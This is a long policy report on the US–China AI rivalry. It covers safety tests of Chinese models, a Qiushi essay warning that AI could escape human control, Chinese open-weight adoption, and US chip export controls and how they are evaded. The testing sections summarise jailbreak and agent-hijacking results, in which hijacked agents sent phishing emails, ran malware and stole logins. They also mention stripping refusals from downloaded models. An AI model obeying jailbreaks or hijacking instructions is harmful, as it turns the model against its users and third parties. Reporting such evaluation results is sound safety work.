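Bauschard complains that Amodei asserts that a Chinese lead in AI would endanger the world without demonstrating it. A lead could be in hacking, robotics, autonomous weapons or energy as well as in benchmark scores. For any particular advantage, he would ask whether it works outside the benchmark, whether its owner can deploy it at scale, whether it beats the other side's countermeasures and whether it will last beyond the next model release.

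In his example, China would have a serious strategic advantage if it had a system that could attack American weapons and infrastructure, and American systems could neither detect the attacks nor recover from them. Ranking one place higher on a general leaderboard would not give China that kind of advantage.

Amodei's own example, AI-driven drones, shows that a military advantage takes much more than a better model. Someone has to design the aircraft, obtain the minerals, make the components, train the units and move the equipment to where the fighting is. A better model might speed up the design and improve the software, but it could not build the factories in the few months before a rival released a similar model.

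Chhabra's testimony has some of the best figures on these other sources of power. China added more than 400 gigawatts of net generating capacity in 2024, over ten times as much as the United States. Its manufacturing and defence industry is more than twice as large as America's, and its shipbuilding capacity is more than 200 times as large. These figures support Bauschard's point that model quality is only one part of national power, but Chhabra uses them to argue for a larger American lead in models. On this view, even parity in AI would favour China, because its factories and shipyards would let it do more with equally good models, so the United States needs better models to make up for its weaknesses elsewhere.

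Anthropic accepts part of the objection. It describes four fronts in the competition: the intelligence of models, adoption at home, distribution abroad, and political stability during the economic transition. It considers intelligence the most important, but says China could make up for slightly weaker models by putting them to use faster. It also warns that the word "race" wrongly suggests a finish line.

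The two sides disagree most about what happens if a lead compounds. Anthropic expects advanced models to speed up research in chips, biotechnology and materials, so an advantage in AI would lead to advantages in other fields. A lead of a few months could then grow into the durable gap that Bauschard asks for, but nobody has yet observed this between two countries.

Remler also objects to the idea of a lead, but because he thinks Chinese AI is already a serious threat. He says that measuring it by its distance from American models makes Washington complacent when the gap grows and defeatist when it shrinks. A system that can run a hacking campaign by itself is dangerous even if an American company has a better one. He counts at least seven Chinese developers with formidable systems and wants the government to publish a risk assessment within 72 hours of each release.

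### The safety record of Chinese developers

Anthropic reports that only three of 13 top Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025, and that none had published results on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks. A company can test a model without publishing the results, but outsiders then cannot confirm that it did. The Chinese government has not run public tests of its own that an American regulator could check.

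In September 2025 NIST, the US government agency that houses CAISI, announced that DeepSeek's R1-0528 had complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's refusals. American reference models complied with 8 percent. Agents built on R1-0528 were also, on average, 12 times more likely than agents built on American models to obey malicious instructions meant to divert them from the user's task. In simulations, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details. The Commerce secretary, whose department includes NIST, declared in the announcement that "American AI dominates", so the department was promoting American products as well as testing them.

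Newer models have a mixed record. Anthropic cites an independent assessment from April 2026 in which Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 failed to refuse requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons far more often than American frontier models, but gives no figures. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) gives more detail about a model from Zhipu AI, which is called Z.ai outside China. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 malicious hacking requests, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. None of the publicly available hijacking attacks worked on it. It answered fewer sensitive biology questions than other Chinese models, but many more than American ones.

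GLM-5.2 did much worse when CAISI gave it tasks instead of questions. It never refused on ten tasks that required it to build a working exploit. It also refused none of the nonprofit SaferAI's offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test. CAISI's two results are compatible because its exploit tasks, unlike its 30 questions, did not state a malicious purpose, and a careful attacker would not state one either.

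How testers run a model affects these comparisons. CAISI ran a downloaded copy of GLM-5.2 on its own servers, without any added safety filters. It tested the American models through cloud services, with the developers' filters, which are separate programs that screen requests and answers, switched on. CAISI cautions that Zhipu AI's own service might have given different results. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that CAISI had also tested downloaded copies of DeepSeek's models.

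This set-up is a fair test of what a criminal could do with a downloaded model. It even understates the risk, because a criminal could also remove the model's trained refusals, which CAISI left in place. The results are weak evidence of how carefully a Chinese company runs its own chatbot.

The result of the DeepSeek comparison also depends on which models were chosen. All four American models came from OpenAI and Anthropic. The Next Web reports that another nonprofit, Far.ai, found hundreds of universal jailbreaks when it examined xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, so a different American sample might have looked less safe. It is just as doubtful that DeepSeek represents Chinese models as a whole, since GLM-5.2 resisted hijacking well. Remler was still citing the 12-fold difference in June 2026, nine months after CAISI published it.

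The problem also appears in GLM-5.3, which is closer to the frontier. Fasano and colleagues got past its safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of attempts, depending on the technique, while the same attacks failed against Claude with its safeguards on. Anthropic was testing a competitor's product against its own, but the security firm Irregular also found worrying behaviour. It reported that GLM-5.3 repeatedly ignored instructions, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). In separate simulations, the model completed three of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model.

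Zhipu AI took some care over the release. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the company held back the parameters for two weeks while vetted security partners evaluated the model, though that gives defenders little time to repair anything. OpenAI and Anthropic instead require organisations to register before they can use the models most capable of building exploits, and can withdraw access later.

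Together, the tests support the claim that Chinese developers' safeguards are weaker, particularly for biology and for hacking tasks that a model carries out on its own. They do not show that Chinese developers are indifferent to safety or that the difference is permanent. Much of the danger comes from open publication, and an American company that published the parameters of an equally capable model would create the same danger.

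### Official concern in China

Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an unusually blunt warning about AI in November 2026. In *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to Meet the Practical Challenges of Global AI Governance"), 青原 (Qing Yuan, 2026) writes that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that in an intelligence explosion AI could develop goals that differ from what people expect and might even threaten human survival. A shorter article on the journal's website, *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026), repeated the passage eleven days later.

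According to jacquesthibs, Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called the essay's language on existential risk the strongest in such an authoritative outlet. Some readers think the essay expresses the journal's own view rather than a change of policy, and others translate the Chinese phrase for "intelligence explosion" more loosely, as an "intelligence burst". The essay calls for firm safety limits, early warning and emergency response systems, and human control at all times. It also calls for room to experiment so that industry can innovate, and does not propose slowing down.

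The essay's diplomatic proposals are modest compared with its warning. Qing Yuan suggests that countries build trust by starting with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief. That order would delay work on controlling frontier models, the problem the essay describes as most alarming. The essay also serves Beijing's interests by attacking unilateral export controls. But a party journal had little need to mention human extinction to make that complaint, which is some evidence that the concern is sincere.

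Legislation is moving slowly in the same direction. On 3 November China's planning agency promised to speed up work on a basic, comprehensive AI law, according to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026). China has no national law devoted to AI yet, but its binding rules require developers to register public-facing AI products and pass a security assessment before deployment. This requirement is stricter than anything in Washington's voluntary framework.

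However, Graham Webster of Stanford University told reporters that those rules target political content and social stability more than catastrophic misuse in hacking or biology, according to The Next Web. Remler goes further and calls the whole system an instrument of political control, pointing out that China's 2025 safety framework lists "challenges to existing social order" among the risks of AI. Both descriptions fit the test results, since Chinese models are trained carefully on politics and much less carefully on exploits. But China's government can already block a release over politics, and it could use the same procedure to block one over hacking.

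### Chinese models in American companies

China also wants foreigners to use its models. After a seven-month joint investigation, the Republican chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party argued that open-weight publication is a deliberate strategy to make other countries dependent. They cited a State Council instruction to build an open-source ecosystem with "international influence", and researchers at a state academy who recommended combining cheap exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding".

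The investigation found that American companies choose Chinese models because they are cheap, easy to adapt and nearly as good as the best, and that the United States has no open-weight alternative to match them. *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (IANS, 2026) reports that Airbnb uses customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models in about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and to summarise roughly 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash has deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost at least $5,000 to run. It estimated that replacing one, which is part of a larger system, could take six months.

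The chairmen compare this with the telecommunications equipment of Huawei and ZTE. Small American carriers bought that equipment because it was cheap, and Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to remove it. The comparison is apt for the cost of switching, but less so for China's control over the technology. Airbnb runs its models on servers in the United States, and the committees accept that this greatly reduces the risk of sending user data to China. Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash has paid a Chinese developer anything. If Beijing restricted foreign access to China's best models, as it has reportedly considered, the copies American companies already have would keep working, and the companies would lose only the upgrades.

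A hidden flaw would be harder to deal with, because companies adapt, rename and pass on these models, and the flaw could remain in every copy. The chairmen warn that ordinary tests may not detect such flaws. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House* (Smalley, 2026) reports that their 12 recommendations include an American open-weight programme and a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. In Global Times' *US lawmakers' request for information from DoorDash on use of Chinese AI* (2026), Chinese experts had already dismissed the inquiry as politically driven and predicted higher costs for American companies. Global Times is a state newspaper, but the companies' reasons for choosing Chinese models suggest that the experts are right about costs.

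The chairmen overreach on one point, their claim that it is no longer safe to assume Chinese models are six months behind in critical areas such as hacking. Barry's analysis for Epoch AI, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, puts GLM-5.3, the model the chairmen cite, that far behind.

### Chinese leadership and unsafe AI are separate dangers

People who argue from competition with China often merge the danger of a Chinese lead with the danger that someone, anywhere, builds an unsafe system. The first depends on Beijing keeping control of powerful AI and using it against others. The second arises when a developer loses control of a model or releases one with dangerous abilities without effective safeguards. Bauschard points out that Amodei warns of AI escaping human control but assumes that in China the same systems will remain obedient tools of the state. Either could happen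 with a Chinese system, but the party could not reliably use a system that had escaped its control.

The evidence raises two fairly distinct concerns. Surveillance in Xinjiang and the PLA's purchases are reasons to fear Chinese power. The jailbreak results and the release of GLM-5.3 are reasons to fear unsafe models. So are the breaches of several of South Korea's largest banks in late September and early October, which the chairmen describe. The attacker reportedly used a Chinese open-source hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. The attacker needed a capable model that was free to download, and it didn't matter which country had the best one.

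Chip controls could reduce both dangers if they work, since a Chinese developer with less compute would build and publish powerful models later. Looser rules at home might help the United States stay ahead but would make an unsafe American system more likely. Krasodomski (2026), in *Is AI really getting out of control?*, a commentary for the British think tank Chatham House, argues that governments should take Anthropic's warning about loss of control seriously but should not use it as a pretext for entrenching American laboratories or escalating the rivalry with Beijing.

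## What do US chip export controls forbid, and how are they evaded?

American export controls require a licence to sell China AI chips above certain technical limits, but do not ban all sales. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can refuse the licence, attach conditions to it or change its policy a few months later, as it has done repeatedly since 2022. Chinese developers have got around the rules by buying restricted chips through intermediaries and by renting them in other countries. Renting was mostly legal until November 2026.

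### How a chip comes under the rules

BIS controls chips by what they can do rather than by name, so an exporter first checks the chip's specifications. If the chip exceeds the limits, the exporter needs a licence to send it to China, Macau or any other country under a US arms embargo, a group the regulations call D:5.

The exporter also needs a licence, wherever the chips are going, if the customer or its ultimate parent company is headquartered in one of those places, so a Chinese company can't avoid this requirement by ordering through a Malaysian subsidiary. A law firm's note, Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026), dates the requirement to November 2023. BIS confirmed in May 2026 that it still applied, because the withdrawal of a later rule had left some doubt.

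BIS then reviews the application with other agencies. Under a "presumption of denial", it rejects the application unless the applicant can overcome that presumption, while under "case-by-case review" it has no default answer. BIS can therefore open or close a market by switching between the two, without changing the list of controlled chips.

The controls also cover goods that never pass through the United States. Nvidia's chips are made in Taiwan, so a rule covering only shipments from the United States would miss most of them. The October 2022 controls included new and expanded "foreign direct product" rules, according to Wilson Sonsini's *BIS Implements New Semiconductor- and Supercomputer-related Export Controls and End-Use Controls* (2022). These rules apply American law to foreign-made goods that depend on American technology or software.

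### Total processing performance

The main technical limit is total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of each operation

The bit length is the number of binary digits the chip uses for each number in a calculation. Many AI chips can do twice as many operations per second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, and multiplying speed by bit length puts both on the same scale. If the results still differ, the exporter must use the highest. The official text, in a copy published by Gomsa (2026), also requires figures for "dense" calculations, not the higher speeds that manufacturers often advertise and that a chip reaches only by skipping zeros in the data.

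A chip that performs 300 trillion operations per second at 16 bits has a TPP of 300 × 16 = 4,800, which is the threshold for the strictest tier of control. Nvidia's H100 performs about 989 trillion, so its TPP is about 15,800, more than three times the threshold. The H200 has the same TPP because it uses the same processor, with larger and faster memory. The H20, which Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, performs 148 trillion and has a TPP of about 2,400, half the threshold.

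BIS also considers performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, because a manufacturer could easily get around a limit on total performance alone by selling many small chips instead of one large one. A data-centre chip with a TPP of only 1,600 falls into the strictest tier if its density is 5.92 or more. A lower tier covers some weaker chips, starting at a TPP of 2,400 for the least dense of them. The H20, which Nvidia evidently designed around these rules, has a TPP of 2,368 and a density of about 2.9, both just under the relevant limits.

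| Chip | Trillion operations per second, 16 bits | TPP | Memory bandwidth, gigabytes per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 148 | 2,400 | 4,000 |
| Nvidia H100 | 989 | 15,800 | 3,350 |
| Nvidia H200 | 989 | 15,800 | 4,800 |
| AMD MI325X | 1,307 | 20,900 | 6,000 |
| Nvidia B200 | 2,250 | 36,000 | 8,000 |

TPP does not measure memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip can read from its memory. But a chip answering users' questions often spends more time fetching the model's parameters than calculating with them. The H20 has less than a sixth of the H100's TPP but reads its memory faster, so it is much better at running models than its TPP suggests.

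### Four years of revisions

The October 2022 controls stopped Nvidia and its rival AMD from selling their high-end AI chips to China, according to *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* (2022), a report by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. The controls covered only chips that were both powerful and able to exchange data with other chips at high speed. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800 and H800, which were about as powerful as the restricted versions but exchanged data more slowly.

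CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* identifies two mistakes in that first design. BIS underestimated how far a developer could get with many weaker chips, which is inefficient but works. BIS also relied too much on connection speed, which manufacturers could understate or leave adjustable after the sale.

In October 2023, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) corrected the second mistake by dropping connection speed from the test and adding performance density. The new limits covered the A800 and H800. BIS also extended the licence requirement to more countries and introduced the headquarters test. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* (2023), the stated purpose was to close loopholes and restrict Beijing's ability to buy or make chips critical for military advantage. Nvidia responded with the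 H20.

In January 2025, during the Biden administration's last week, BIS published the "diffusion rule", its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide and sorted countries into tiers. It also added a control on the parameters of certain advanced closed models. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* (2025), the official aim was to keep advanced AI from malicious actors while supplying countries and companies that accepted security conditions.

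The rule never took effect in practice. In May 2025, after protests from industry and allied governments, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. Morrison Foerster reports that BIS promised a replacement but said little about what it would contain, so for a year and a half companies could not be sure which parts of the old rule still applied. BIS formally rescinded most of it in November 2026.

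The government reversed its policy on the H20 more quickly. In April 2025 it told Nvidia that the chip needed a licence after all, citing the risk that it would end up in a Chinese supercomputer, although no published threshold had changed. In July the administration relented, and Howard Lutnick, the Commerce secretary, defended the sales as a way to keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. The administration justified both decisions as serving American security.

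### Licences for the H200

Later in 2025, after a summit with Xi Jinping, President Trump said he would allow sales of the much more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect by replacing the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. AMD's MI325X is just under both limits, while Nvidia's B200 exceeds them.

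Exporters must meet a long list of conditions:

- American customers must not have to wait longer for their orders, and foundries must not divert capacity from them.
- Chinese customers may receive no more than half the computing power that American customers have received in the same product.
- Neither the buyer nor anyone using the chips remotely may be a military or other prohibited user.
- An independent American laboratory must test a sample from every shipment before it leaves the country.

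The cap is less strict than it sounds because it is set separately for each product and rises with that product's total American sales since launch. The laboratory confirms that a chip is no more powerful than the licence allows, but it cannot confirm where the chip goes afterwards. For that, BIS depends mostly on descriptions of the buyer's own security and customer checks. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* concludes that the conditions are hard to enforce and that the policy gives China high-end chips it would not otherwise have.

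One condition could affect open-weight models. A Chinese cloud company that buys H200s must ensure that the parameters of models trained on them go only to users named in the licence application, unless BIS agrees otherwise. Read literally, this would stop the company's customers from publishing such a model for anyone to download. BIS would probably struggle to detect a breach, since a published model carries no reliable sign of which chips its developer used.

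The policy also treats chips inside China more leniently than Chinese-owned chips elsewhere. BIS kept the presumption of denial for Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, so a Chinese developer had a better chance of a licence for H200s in Shanghai than for the same chips in its own data centre in Malaysia. This is possibly because BIS knows the exporter and the address when chips are sold directly to China, but chips in Shanghai are also harder for American inspectors to reach.

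The US then approved many chip exports to China, but few chips were delivered. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) reports that BIS approved licences for that many Nvidia and AMD chips between December 2025 and May 2026, according to House Foreign Affairs Committee records that label the entries "Approved, not shipped". The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster. Yet Kessler told Congress in July 2026 that only a "very small quantity" of H200s had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). Even with a US licence, a sale depends on a Chinese company choosing to buy the chips and Beijing letting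 them in.

Shipments then picked up briefly. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's product family to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, according to a Reuters story in Ya Libnan's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Using $30,000 as a rough guess at the average price, that would be about 80,000 chips, less than a tenth of the number approved by May. On 17 November Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company had stopped shipping them and had no plans to resume. The January policy could remain in force even though the trade it allowed had stopped. Kress did not explain the halt or say whether it was permanent.

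### Chipmaking equipment

China could do without Nvidia if it could make enough good chips itself, so Washington also controls the machines that make them. The October 2022 rule covered some of this equipment, and in December 2024 BIS (2024) tightened the controls, arguing that China wanted advanced chip production to modernise its military and support programmes for weapons of mass destruction. CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls* reports that BIS also added 140 organisations to its Entity List, which names foreign organisations that exporters need a licence to supply with listed goods. Much of the best equipment comes from Japan and the Netherlands, and BIS offered exemptions to countries that adopted similar controls. Huawei's Mate 60 Pro phone, released in 2023, already contained a processor that a Chinese foundry had made with a 7-nanometre process,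 although the controls aimed to hold China to processes older than 14 or 16 nanometres.

### Renting chips abroad

With remote access, a developer sends its data and code over the internet to a data centre in another country, runs the training there and downloads the finished model.

For years, American law barely restricted remote access to computing power. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, explains that BIS decided in 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, and repeated this in 2014. Both opinions predate large language models. Chinese companies used the gap early. CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update* reports that iFlytek, a Chinese speech-recognition company, rented access to Nvidia's A100 through third parties after the 2022 controls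 cut off sales.

On 12 January 2026, the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS authority over remote access itself (Latham & Watkins, 2026). The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's brief *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* supported the idea but warned that the Senate's version defined cloud services too narrowly.

The November 2026 rule regulates the hardware rather than the rental contract. Anyone who exports advanced chips, re-exports them or transfers them within a country now needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use the chips to provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another D:5 country. The rule applies to data centres anywhere in the world. BIS could act under its existing powers because the rule still controls chips.

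"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP. That is about 760 H100s or H200s, at 15,800 TPP each, or about 330 of the newer B200s. This is a low limit for a frontier developer. DeepSeek reported that it trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s, which total about 32 million TPP. So the rule would have covered a cluster well under half the size of the one used to train this two-year-old model.

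Suppose a data-centre company in Japan orders 2,000 H200s and plans to rent 1,000 of them to a Chinese developer. Those 1,000 chips have 15.8 million TPP, so the supplier needs a licence if it knows of the plan. If the company buys the chips for Japanese customers and later rents them to the Chinese developer instead, the rule can still apply. Morrison Foerster notes that it covers changes of use, even by someone who took no part in the original sale. The rule also applies to American chips inside a foreign-made server, however small their share of the server's value.

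The obvious way to evade such a limit is to spread the work over several buildings, so BIS added together the capacity of "linked" data centres, which share resources and balance work as if they were one. The limit should therefore restrict training more than running a finished model for users. Training requires thousands of chips to exchange data constantly, whereas separate sites can each answer some of the users' questions without being linked.

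The controls also depend on what suppliers know, and BIS expects data centres, foundries and exporters to investigate who directly or indirectly owns or controls their customers. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) describes an exemption for the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies. The exemption spares a large and fairly harmless business, but the chips that run these systems can also train language models, and American officials can't easily tell from outside how the chips are being used.

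Data centres that were already serving Chinese companies above the limit when the rule took effect on 19 November have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". BIS issued the rule as an interim final rule, which lets an agency act first and consult afterwards. It is accepting comments until 19 January and could still revise the rule. BIS also makes several claims in the rule about the legality of earlier data-centre deals with Chinese customers. Morrison Foerster calls these claims contestable, and operators who relied on the opinions of 2009 and 2014 have good reason to contest them.

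### The five added countries and the foundries

The same rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the customer belongs to an American company. Exporters who use this exception must file monthly reports. Lutnick determined that the five countries carry a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). For example, the White House claims that Moonshot AI trained Kimi K3 on banned chips in Thailand.

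The controls also hurt companies that have done nothing illegal. Thailand has data-centre projects worth 750 billion baht in preparation. According to Thailand Business News' *US AI Chip Curbs Put Thailand's 750-Billion-Baht Data Centre Pipeline* (2026), the restrictions on serving Chinese customers are likely to affect these projects even though their direct exposure is limited. The exception for American companies also gives firms such as Microsoft and Amazon an advantage over local competitors, which have to wait for a licence to buy the same chips.

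Another part of the rule concerns foundries, which make chips to other companies' designs. A Chinese company could design its own chips instead of buying Nvidia's, and use a front company to order them from a foundry in Taiwan or South Korea. Foundries already had to presume that any logic chip made with a process of 16 or 14 nanometres or finer was a controlled AI chip. They could rebut that presumption if the designer had American approval, if the foundry verified the chip itself, or if an approved packaging company confirmed that the finished chip had fewer than 30 billion transistors, compared with 80 billion in an Nvidia H100.

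BIS has now closed all but the first of these routes for designers that are based, or have an ultimate parent based, in the five added countries or certain countries of concern, including China and Russia. *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* ("US Closes 'Fast Track' for AI Chips Routed through Southeast Asia"), a South Korean trade newspaper report (이, 2026), describes the concern that Chinese investors could set up a company in Southeast Asia, divide an AI chip into pieces that each stay under the transistor limit, and have a Korean or Taiwanese foundry make them. Small chip designers with no Chinese connection had used the same routes because they lacked American approval. Six of the 24 approved packaging companies are South Korean, including Samsung, and they may lose business from Southeast Asia.

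### Smuggling and the Megaspeed case

Smuggling is the older problem. Typically, a buyer in a country with looser rules orders the chips, declares itself or another permitted company to be the user, and sends them on to China. The exporter's paperwork can be in order because the deception usually happens a step or two later, in a place where BIS has few staff and depends on the local government.

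Federal prosecutors allege a scheme to divert servers containing Nvidia chips from Supermicro, an American manufacturer, to China. The sales at issue came to about $2.5 billion. If a server with eight chips costs between $300,000 and $500,000, those sales would cover 5,000 to 8,000 servers with 40,000 to 67,000 chips. Even 40,000 chips would be more than 50 times the amount that now counts as significant for a data centre. One case isn't enough to estimate total smuggling, because successful schemes go undetected.

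The sums in the Megaspeed case are larger, but the facts are less clear. Megaspeed is a Singapore company that bought Nvidia chips for data centres, and American officials suspect it of passing some of them to China. Johnson cites reports of $12 billion in deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia. The Information reported in a headline that more than $7 billion in chip sales to China came about through Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive. That is about three times Nvidia's licensed sales to China in its best recent quarter. But "sales to China" might mean chips that crossed the border, which would be smuggling, or chips that stayed in Southeast Asia for Chinese customers to rent.

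Ownership could decide whether the second kind was legal. Stan describes Megaspeed as a Singapore company and Johnson calls it Chinese. If its ultimate parent was in China, it needed a licence for every advanced chip it bought after November 2023, even those that never left Singapore. If it really was Singaporean, it could buy chips without a licence and rent them to Chinese companies until the new rule took effect. Shell companies exist largely to make ownership hard to trace, and an exporter with billions of dollars of orders at stake has little incentive to investigate.

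BIS added Megaspeed to the Entity List only after the company had made its purchases, so the listing can stop further shipments but not bring back chips that have already moved. EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) reports that House Democrats have asked for records to find out whether officials mishandled the investigation.

Jensen Huang's brief resignation from Nvidia made the delay a political problem. According to Stan, he resigned after admitting an affair with Alice Huang. The relationship gives investigators a reason to ask whether Nvidia examined Megaspeed as carefully as it would any other customer, but it does not show that Nvidia broke the law or knew of any diversion. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, calls the November rule the first policy response to the scandal. The scandal probably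 affected the rule's timing more than its content, since the industry had long expected a rule on remote access and The Information had reported that officials were finalising one.

The rule's authorship was more unusual. BIS announced that officials at the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, which advises the president, had written the text and directed the bureau to issue it. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan's publication, The Next Web, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." BIS gave no reason in the announcement, but the White House may no longer have trusted the bureau to write the rule, given the complaints about Megaspeed and the rush to approve H200 sales.

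To carry out the rule, BIS must still process licence applications for five more countries, judge which data centres serve Chinese customers and check on chips that may have changed hands several times. It must also watch for governments that tolerate evasion, which could face import restrictions or new licence requirements. Singapore and Malaysia know more than Washington about the companies on their territory, so enforcement will depend partly on cooperation from governments that the rule has just singled out as risky.

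## Do the export controls slow Chinese AI development?

The export controls probably slow Chinese AI development, but so far by months rather than years. Chinese developers complain that they have too few chips, and Huawei, the country's leading designer of AI chips, will produce less than 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. But China has obtained so many American chips by other routes that nobody has yet seen what fully enforced controls would do. Towards 2030, the effect will increasingly depend on how many good chips China can make itself.

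### From fewer chips to weaker models

A developer with too few chips has to train smaller models, run fewer experiments or serve fewer users. The evidence is best for training. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* looked at 130 Chinese language models released between 2017 and 2024 and found that developers had trained over 90 percent of them on Western hardware. According to a 2026 Epoch AI study of Huawei, DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but could not complete a training run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia.

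The compute needed for a frontier training run has grown by an average of 4.2 times a year since 2018, according to McGuire in *China's AI Chip Deficit*. Sceptics point out that DeepSeek needed only 2,048 Nvidia H800s to train V3 in 2024. After two years of growth at McGuire's rate, a developer would need almost 18 times as many of the same chips, or about 36,000, to hold V3's place relative to the frontier in late 2026.

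The effect on experiments is harder to estimate. Parrack (2026) estimates in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, written for the research group Forethought, that a leading American developer has about 3.5 times as much compute as its Chinese counterpart, which makes its research perhaps 1.9 times as fast. The gain in speed is smaller than the compute advantage because many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones. No company publishes enough about its experiments for outsiders to check the speed estimate.

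The controls do least to stop people outside China from using Chinese models. Anyone with suitable chips can run an open-weight model, and *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* (Bresnick, 2026) argues that America's lead in chips and cloud services helps these models spread. McGuire told CFR that Moonshot's Kimi K3, for example, needs specialised cloud chips, almost all of which come from American firms. If Moonshot is short of chips, it earns less from its own service and has less money for its next model, but an American company can still rent American chips to run K3. Inside China, there are fewer chips to rent, which limits how widely companies and the security services can use AI.

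Anthropic reports that several executives at top Chinese laboratories expect to fall further behind for lack of compute and blame the export controls. One executive at a large Chinese cloud company called the impact of supplying the restricted chips "huge, really huge". Anthropic selected these remarks to support its case, and an executive who wants to buy chips has a reason to stress the shortage. DeepSeek's statements are more convincing, because it has repeatedly named compute as its biggest constraint, including to other researchers in the technical paper for its V3.2 model.

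Beijing has not always let companies buy the chips they want. In December 2025 McGuire thought its refusal to allow imports of Nvidia's H20 was "almost certainly a negotiating tactic" to get a better chip. Washington then offered the much better H200, but hardly any had reached China by July 2026. Beijing seems to have been willing, at least for a while, to accept slower AI progress for the sake of its own chip industry.

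### How much computing power Huawei can make

McGuire estimates that Huawei will produce 4 percent as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent as much in 2027. This is the most quoted estimate, and Anthropic uses it in *2028*. McGuire took the performance of each chip from the two companies' published plans and multiplied it by the number of chips he expected each company to make. He assumed Nvidia would make 6.75 million chips in 2026 and about 10 million in 2027.

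The percentages come from McGuire's high case for Huawei, in which it makes two million chips in 2026 and four million in 2027. In his median case it makes half as many, and its share is under 3 percent in 2026 and 1 percent in 2027. So Anthropic, which wants the controls to look effective, quoted the figures less favourable to its argument. In both cases Huawei's share falls although its output doubles, because Nvidia also makes more chips and improves them faster. McGuire expects Nvidia's best chip to be 17 times as powerful as Huawei's by the second half of 2027.

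Epoch AI reached a similar result by a different method, estimating how many chips Huawei could equip with memory from each of its sources. Its median estimate for 2026 is 1.5 million Huawei chips, equal in processing power to 880,000 Nvidia H100s. Nvidia's 5.9 million chips equal 23 million H100s. Huawei's total is just under 4 percent of Nvidia's, and at most 6 percent across Epoch AI's range. Both estimates probably overstate Huawei's position because they rely on its advertised performance, and its software uses the hardware less efficiently than Nvidia's does.

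Memory is the main bottleneck in Chinese AI chip production. An AI chip needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory dies beside the processor that supply it with data quickly enough to keep it busy. Chinese firms stockpiled more than ten million foreign stacks before American controls on HBM took effect in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. Only about 240,000 of Huawei's 1.5 million chips use Chinese HBM, while half use a slower type of memory. If Huawei had to rely on Chinese HBM alone, its output could stay at about 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028.

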